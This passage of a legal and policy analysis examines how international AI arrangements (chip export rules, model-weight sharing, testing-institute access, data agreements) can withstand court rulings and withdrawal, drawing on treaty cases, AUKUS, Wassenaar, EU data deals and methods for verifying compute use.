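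Binding agreements also give companies a clear legal basis for sharing data, which a memorandum cannot. Iceland's passenger data agreement with the EU took effect on 1 December 2026. *Iceland Extends Airport Booking Data Collection* (Teige, 2026) reports that some European airlines had previously believed they had no legal authority to give Iceland the records. An AI developer might hesitate for the same reason if a foreign testing institute asked for its users' prompts.

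### Why an American court may not enforce a treaty

José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required the police who arrested him to tell him that he could contact his consulate, but they had not done so. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín. President George W. Bush then told state courts to comply.

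In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that the United States had an international duty to obey the International Court of Justice's ruling but held that Texas courts did not have to, and Texas executed Medellín that August. The treaties involved were not "self-executing", which means that American courts could not apply them unless Congress passed a further law. It had not, and the president could not replace such a law with an order.

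Suppose the United States promised Japan by treaty to give 90 days' notice before cutting off access to AI models. If the treaty were not self-executing, a Japanese company could not use it in an American court to block a Commerce Department letter ending that access. Japan could go to an international court only if the United States had accepted that court's authority, and a president can withdraw that acceptance. In 2005, President Bush withdrew the United States from the protocol that had let Mexico bring its case.

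Presidents can also leave the main treaty. When President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court threw out the case without deciding whether the Senate had to agree. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The Trump administration left in 2020 without giving that notice, arguing that the requirement was unconstitutional. Since December 2023 a statute has prohibited the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has ruled on it.

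An executive agreement is usually easier to end than a treaty, but it can be stronger in court if Congress has authorised it. The CLOUD Act, for example, lets American companies answer certain demands from foreign police directly if the foreign government has an executive agreement with the United States. Britain's agreement has been in force since October 2022, and a company that hands over data under it can rely on the statute without having to prove that the agreement is self-executing.

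### The exemption for Australia and Britain

American arms exports normally need a State Department licence. In 2007 the United States signed treaties with Australia and Britain to remove that requirement for some defence goods. The Senate took three years to approve them. It declared that the British treaty was not self-executing, although the preamble described it as self-executing, and Congress had to pass a separate law. Companies then made little use of the treaties because the conditions were cumbersome.

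In December 2023 Congress wrote a broader exemption into the Arms Export Control Act to support AUKUS, the American security partnership with Australia and Britain. Both countries had to show that their export controls were comparable to American ones and that they exempted American exporters in return. The State Department certified this on 15 August 2024, and the exemption began on 1 September. It covers only approved companies and institutions, and the State Department keeps a list of technologies that still need a licence.

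A president could not repeal the exemption, although officials could weaken it by adding technologies to the list. The Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* poses little threat to the exemption, because that ruling protected the president's power to dismiss officials, whereas the Constitution expressly gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade.

The exemption mostly does not cover AI chips or model weights, which BIS controls under ECRA. In April 2024 BIS dropped most of its own licence requirements for the two countries by regulation, and it could restore them the same way. Congress could add a section to ECRA letting developers share weights or model access with named foreign testing institutes. That would have given the British institute a legal answer to the June 2026 export order, but it would not have helped in September, when the companies kept models from the institute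 at the White House's request.

The partners also have to accept burdens in return for an exemption like this. Australia created new criminal offences for sharing controlled defence technology with foreigners, even inside Australia, and universities worried about the effect on their foreign researchers. Congress would probably offer similar terms for AI only to a few close allies.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

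The Wassenaar Arrangement is not based on a treaty. Since 1996 its members, now 42 countries including Russia but not China, have agreed on lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, which each member controls under its own law. A court can strike down only its own country's rule, so no single judgment could end the arrangement.

Countries can take years to turn an international agreement into national rules. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control certain hacking tools. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a draft rule in 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to report software flaws to colleagues abroad. The members revised the wording in 2017, and BIS adopted its rule in October 2021. If a control on AI models took eight years, most of the models it described would probably no longer be in use.

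Wassenaar members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a change. Russia has reportedly blocked many proposals since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In September 2024, BIS went ahead with its own controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment. It exempted many exports to countries that adopted matching rules, and the EU added similar items to its control list in 2025.

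This method works well when a few willing countries make nearly all the goods. It may suit model weights better than Wassenaar does, particularly since four signatories of the San Francisco Declaration (Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) are not Wassenaar members. But any government in such a group can relax its rule without breaking an obligation to the others.

### Asking the court first

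An EU institution or member state can ask the Court of Justice whether a planned international agreement is lawful. If the court says no, the agreement cannot take effect unless the parties amend it or the EU changes its own treaties. An early opinion could have exposed the wrong legal basis of the 2004 passenger-data agreement before airlines relied on it. The Parliament asked for an opinion that April, but EU governments concluded the agreement in May without waiting for it.

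The EU procedure for seeking the Court of Justice's opinion in advance applies to international agreements, so it could not have protected Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, which each rested on a decision that the European Commission adopted alone. The United States has no equivalent procedure, because federal courts do not give advisory opinions.

The main drawback is delay, since the court took about two and a half years to review the Canadian agreement. Governments with a deadline are unlikely to wait that long. In September 2026, a draft EU–US framework for searching each other's national databases went to the Council as its deadline approached (Kimery, 2026, *EU sends US biometric border-sharing deal to Council as deadline looms*).

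A court opinion would be most useful for the parts of an AI agreement that change slowly, such as the rules on personal data in test logs, and least useful for a list of dangerous models. In a joint statement, Canada and the European Union (2026) announced that they would work together on cloud services, computing power and AI models. If that work leads to a binding exchange of user data, the two sides have good reason to ask the court for an opinion before they sign.

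### Grace periods and fallbacks

A grace period keeps an arrangement running temporarily after a court rejects it. Either side could end the 2004 passenger agreement with 90 days' notice, and the court cited this when it preserved the Commission's decision until 30 September 2006. The negotiators still missed that date by about a week. A similar period would have spared companies the sudden loss of Privacy Shield in 2020. The parties cannot force a court to grant a grace period, but a fixed notice period in the agreement gives judges a reason to do so.

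During a grace period, people whose rights the court has just upheld remain unprotected. A buyer could also use the time to stockpile chips or copy weights. After either the bank or the Canadian agreement ends, the recipient must keep protecting the data it already holds. A similar promise would protect weights less well, since one secret copy is enough to run the model.

Companies need a fallback in case an arrangement ends without warning. After both Schrems judgments, they could use standard contractual clauses. Institutes that share evaluations could write their own prompts in advance, so that testing could continue if a court stopped the exchange of real users' prompts. A data centre could keep some chips that do not depend on American licences, though these would probably be slower or more expensive.

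Fallbacks cost money to maintain, and they may share the defect of the arrangement they replace. Meta was using standard contractual clauses as its fallback when it was fined €1.2 billion. Having a fallback also makes it less urgent to repair the original arrangement. The negotiators had to move quickly on the bank data on SWIFT's European server because there was no fallback for it.

### Keeping the parts separate

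If the parts of an arrangement can stand alone, a court can strike out one and leave the rest. In Schrems I, the Court of Justice found that the defective articles of the Safe Harbor decision could not be separated from the others, so it invalidated the whole decision. Putting the parts in separate legal texts is safer than adding a severability clause. Such a clause would not have settled the matter, because the court looks at whether the remainder still makes sense.

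The AI Diffusion Rule is the best example of what separating provisions could have saved. Foreign governments objected mainly to its chip quotas, but when BIS abandoned the rule, it also dropped its controls on model weights, which might have survived in a separate rule.

However, governments often accept one part of a deal in exchange for another. Malaysia, for example, still had its obligations on export controls after the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs that the United States had agreed to limit in return. A country in that position would want its own obligations to end if the other part of the deal did.

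### Redress set up by statute

In Schrems II the court objected that American promises gave Europeans no rights they could enforce before a judge. A tribunal created by Congress would have met much of that objection. It would also answer Latombe's argument that a regulation cannot by itself establish the review court under Executive Order 14086.

Congress did something similar in the Judicial Redress Act of 2015, which lets citizens of approved countries sue US agencies over some misuses of their personal records. The Act accompanied an EU–US agreement on law enforcement data (published by the US Department of Justice) that includes an article on judicial redress. However, the Act does little about intelligence surveillance, and the Attorney General can withdraw a country's approval in certain circumstances.

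The bank data agreement promises people of any nationality a process for seeking judicial redress under US law, but under a later article it confers no right on any person. Europeans must therefore depend on whatever American law already offers them, and a court that applied Schrems II to the agreement might well find that inadequate.

A statute takes time and votes, and Congress passed none for any of the three frameworks. Because of *Slaughter*, Congress may also no longer be able to protect the members of an executive tribunal from dismissal. It could send complaints to the ordinary federal courts, but those courts require proof of a concrete injury, which people can seldom provide when surveillance is secret. Statutory redress matters most where people's data is involved. Companies that lose access to chips or weights would probably gain more from advance notice.

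### Notice before withdrawal

Ending the bank agreement requires six months' notice, and the two sides must consult first. The new Canadian text, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Agreement between Canada and the European Union* (2025), requires 120 days' notice for either suspension or termination. It also requires each side to tell the other about planned measures that may affect the agreement.

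Under clauses like these, the June 2026 order that gave Anthropic 90 minutes would have breached an international promise. A duty to warn could also have given Singapore and Malaysia a chance to respond before BIS imposed its chip rule in November. After *Medellín*, an American court might not enforce either duty, but an open breach would at least harm the United States diplomatically.

A government that discovers thieves copying a model's weights may need to cut off access within hours. The United States would therefore insist on a security exception and might then use it routinely. The parties could limit the exception by requiring written reasons within a few days and making emergency measures expire after a month unless the government justified them again. The bank agreement has a narrower exception, which allows immediate suspension only if the other side breaks its obligations.

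Some European governments want quicker exits from agreements. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed letting the EU end police data deals after a "radical change of regime" in the partner country, according to Euronews' *The Hague wants EU police data deals to end after ‘regime change’* (2026). One of the EU's laws on tariff cuts for American goods expires at the end of 2029. The EU can also suspend tariff preferences if the United States keeps tariffs above 15 percent on certain European metal products, according to Ibec's *EU Parliament and Council Approves Key Tariff Legislation Under EU-US Agreement* (2026). A right to suspend after a specific breach encourages the other side to keep its promises, whereas an unrestricted right to leave mostly makes the arrangement less reliable.

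### How far can verification replace legal trust?

Technical verification can show whether a government is keeping a promise, but it cannot make the promise lawful or stop a government from withdrawing. It would not have saved Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, because the court objected mainly to what American law allowed. It would be more useful for detecting hidden violations, such as a secret data centre or a false test result.

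Baker and colleagues say verifiers must check both that a country is using its declared AI chips as it claims and that it is not using undeclared chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how to locate chips, confirm that nobody is using them for a prohibited training run, and confirm that testers have examined the right model. They conclude that most of the methods need years of research.

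| Method | Readiness | What the monitored side must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Could begin immediately | Foreign inspectors inside its data centres |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Could begin with little preparation, but effectiveness is unclear | Outsiders questioning its employees |
| Chips that report their own location | Need better protection against tampering | New or modified chips that reveal roughly where they are |
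| Devices that record traffic between chips or their power use | Unsolved technical problems | Foreign-approved equipment attached to its chips |
| Testing a model inside a sealed part of a chip | Basic versions are close, but may not withstand a determined government | Approved test code running beside its weights |

Verifiers could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it and comparing the results, but they would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code or the model. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how fast data can move in and out of small groups of chips, such as groups of 128. Such a group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. This limit would require physical access to the chips but not to the developer's code.

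A country could try to evade these checks by spreading a training run over many small sites. Inspectors might then have to monitor data centres with only a few thousand chips, which would make verification more expensive and intrusive. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres.

In November 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one tamper-resistant monitoring device in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. Two years later, no government appears to be relying on such a device.

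Verification could still make some arrangements more stable. Baker and colleagues argue that checking how buyers use exported chips could replace bans on whole countries. If a Malaysian-owned data centre could prove where its chips were and who was using them, BIS would have less reason to require a licence for every shipment to it.

Under the bank data agreement, human reviewers from both sides verify compliance by examining a random sample of the Treasury's searches. The European reviewers have to sign secrecy agreements, with possible criminal penalties, and can read some documents only at the Treasury. By the sixth review, most of the Commission's members had done the previous one, and they chose to spend their time on documents instead of revisiting the overseers' offices or watching a demonstration of the searches. They may have been right that they already knew the system, but routine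 can make inspectors less alert.

### Legal objections to inspections

Inspections can also violate people's rights. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and in 1978 the Supreme Court held that safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a workplace without the owner's consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention sends international inspectors into private factories, so the statute Congress passed in 1998 to carry it out makes officials seek a warrant when an owner will not consent. Although the treaty's inspection rules are strong, the statute also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

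An AI developer could also object that inspectors might reveal its trade secrets. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets that a company submitted under a promise of confidentiality. Congress or BIS would also need to exempt foreign inspectors from the deemed export rules before inspections began.

In Europe, inspectors who read test logs or question staff would handle personal data. The Court of Justice has also held that fundamental rights protect business premises against arbitrary searches. An EU inspection agreement would therefore need rules on when inspectors may enter, what they may copy and how a company can complain to a judge.

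Devices could avoid some of these objections if they reported only whether a data centre had stayed within an agreed limit, because inspectors would learn much less about the developer's work and there would be less personal data to protect. But a government would still need a law or contract to make a private data centre install the device, and a company could challenge either in court.
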